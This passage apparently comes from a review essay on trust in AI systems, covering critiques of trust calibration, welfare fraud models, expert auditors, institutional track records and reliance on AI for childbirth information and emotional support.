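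*Where is this coming from?* (2026) studied AI for people seeking information around childbirth. Participants feared, among other things, that their data might reach child protective services, a concern that accuracy figures don't address. The researchers treat this fear as a reason to build in privacy from the start. They also recommend giving people several ways to verify information, because not everyone trusts clinicians.

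It is less clear how relationships would work at scale. A developer can spend years working with one community, but its model may later be used in hundreds of hospitals whose patients have never heard of the developer. A document listing whom the developer consulted could at least show a new hospital that patients like its own were not consulted.

### Is trust the wrong target?

All these accounts still aim at well-founded trust. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers use trust calibration far beyond the decisions it suits. Calibration works when the options and goals are settled and somebody can establish whether the advice was right, but many real decisions don't meet those conditions.

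Their example is a hiker at a fork in a foggy path, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her reliance was appropriate by the usual measures, since she accepted correct advice. But she might have done better to wait, turn back or call someone with more experience, options the tool never presented.

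Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which AI could help: choosing between options, choosing a strategy for deciding, and working out what the goals and options are. Most experiments on trust cover only the choice of whether to accept a recommendation. The same problem arises in welfare, where a city can ask which applications to investigate and then whether staff trust the model that picks them. Even perfectly calibrated trust in that model would not lead a caseworker to ask whether the city should take a different approach. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to focus on preventing fraud in the first place.

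The hiking example is weaker than it looks, because Lee and See's idea of functional specificity already covers a person who should trust a tool about distance but not about safety. A one-line statement of intended use ("finds the shortest path, ignores weather") might have been enough to warn the hiker. The argument is stronger where nobody can say what the right answer is, or where talking to the AI changes what the person wants. Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that judging a decision by its process is difficult, because few people would call the hiker's choice a success.

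### Depending on what one cannot check

Even if transparency doesn't aim to increase trust, people still have to decide whether to trust a system. A claimant who can't inspect the welfare office's model must decide whether to apply, what to disclose and whether to appeal. Dong and colleagues note that people who fear a false accusation of fraud may not claim money they are entitled to. Experts also depend on work they can't check. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, Koskinen cites the philosopher John Hardwig's argument that much scientific knowledge rests on the trustworthiness of other researchers, because no one person can verify it all.

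Knowles and Richards conclude that the public needs expert auditors with the power to stop harmful systems, and that documentation should give those auditors evidence. Richards had led the work on IBM's method for making FactSheets, so their conclusion is partly a documentation researcher's view of what documents can't do alone. Knowles and Richards also suggest that explaining to the public how a model works could reduce trust, by implying that everyone has to check it for themselves. They offer no experiment to support this, but participants in BritainThinks' research expected others to do the checking.

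Auditors don't solve the problem of trust if people distrust the authorities that appoint them. Knowles, Richards and their co-authors write in the 2023 paper that regulation is "hardly a comfort" to people whom the legal system has treated badly. A promise of fair treatment may not help much either. In Dong and colleagues' UK study, telling people that they could appeal to a human made no significant difference to their preferences, even though they believed it.

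A record of what the institution has done might be more convincing. A welfare office could publish how many appeals succeed, how long people wait for their money, and which systems it has withdrawn and why. Knowles and Richards similarly recommend that institutions publicly acknowledge when they find and discontinue harmful AI. By that standard, Amsterdam's decision to scrap Smart Check is a better reason to trust the city than its earlier assurances, and the register ought to record it.

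Some people depend on a system whether or not they trust it. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of people who use AI for emotional support, found that older and poorer users adopted it for its practical benefits and that trust was not a factor. Lowering their trust might not change what they do, so a warning may protect them less than a safer system would.
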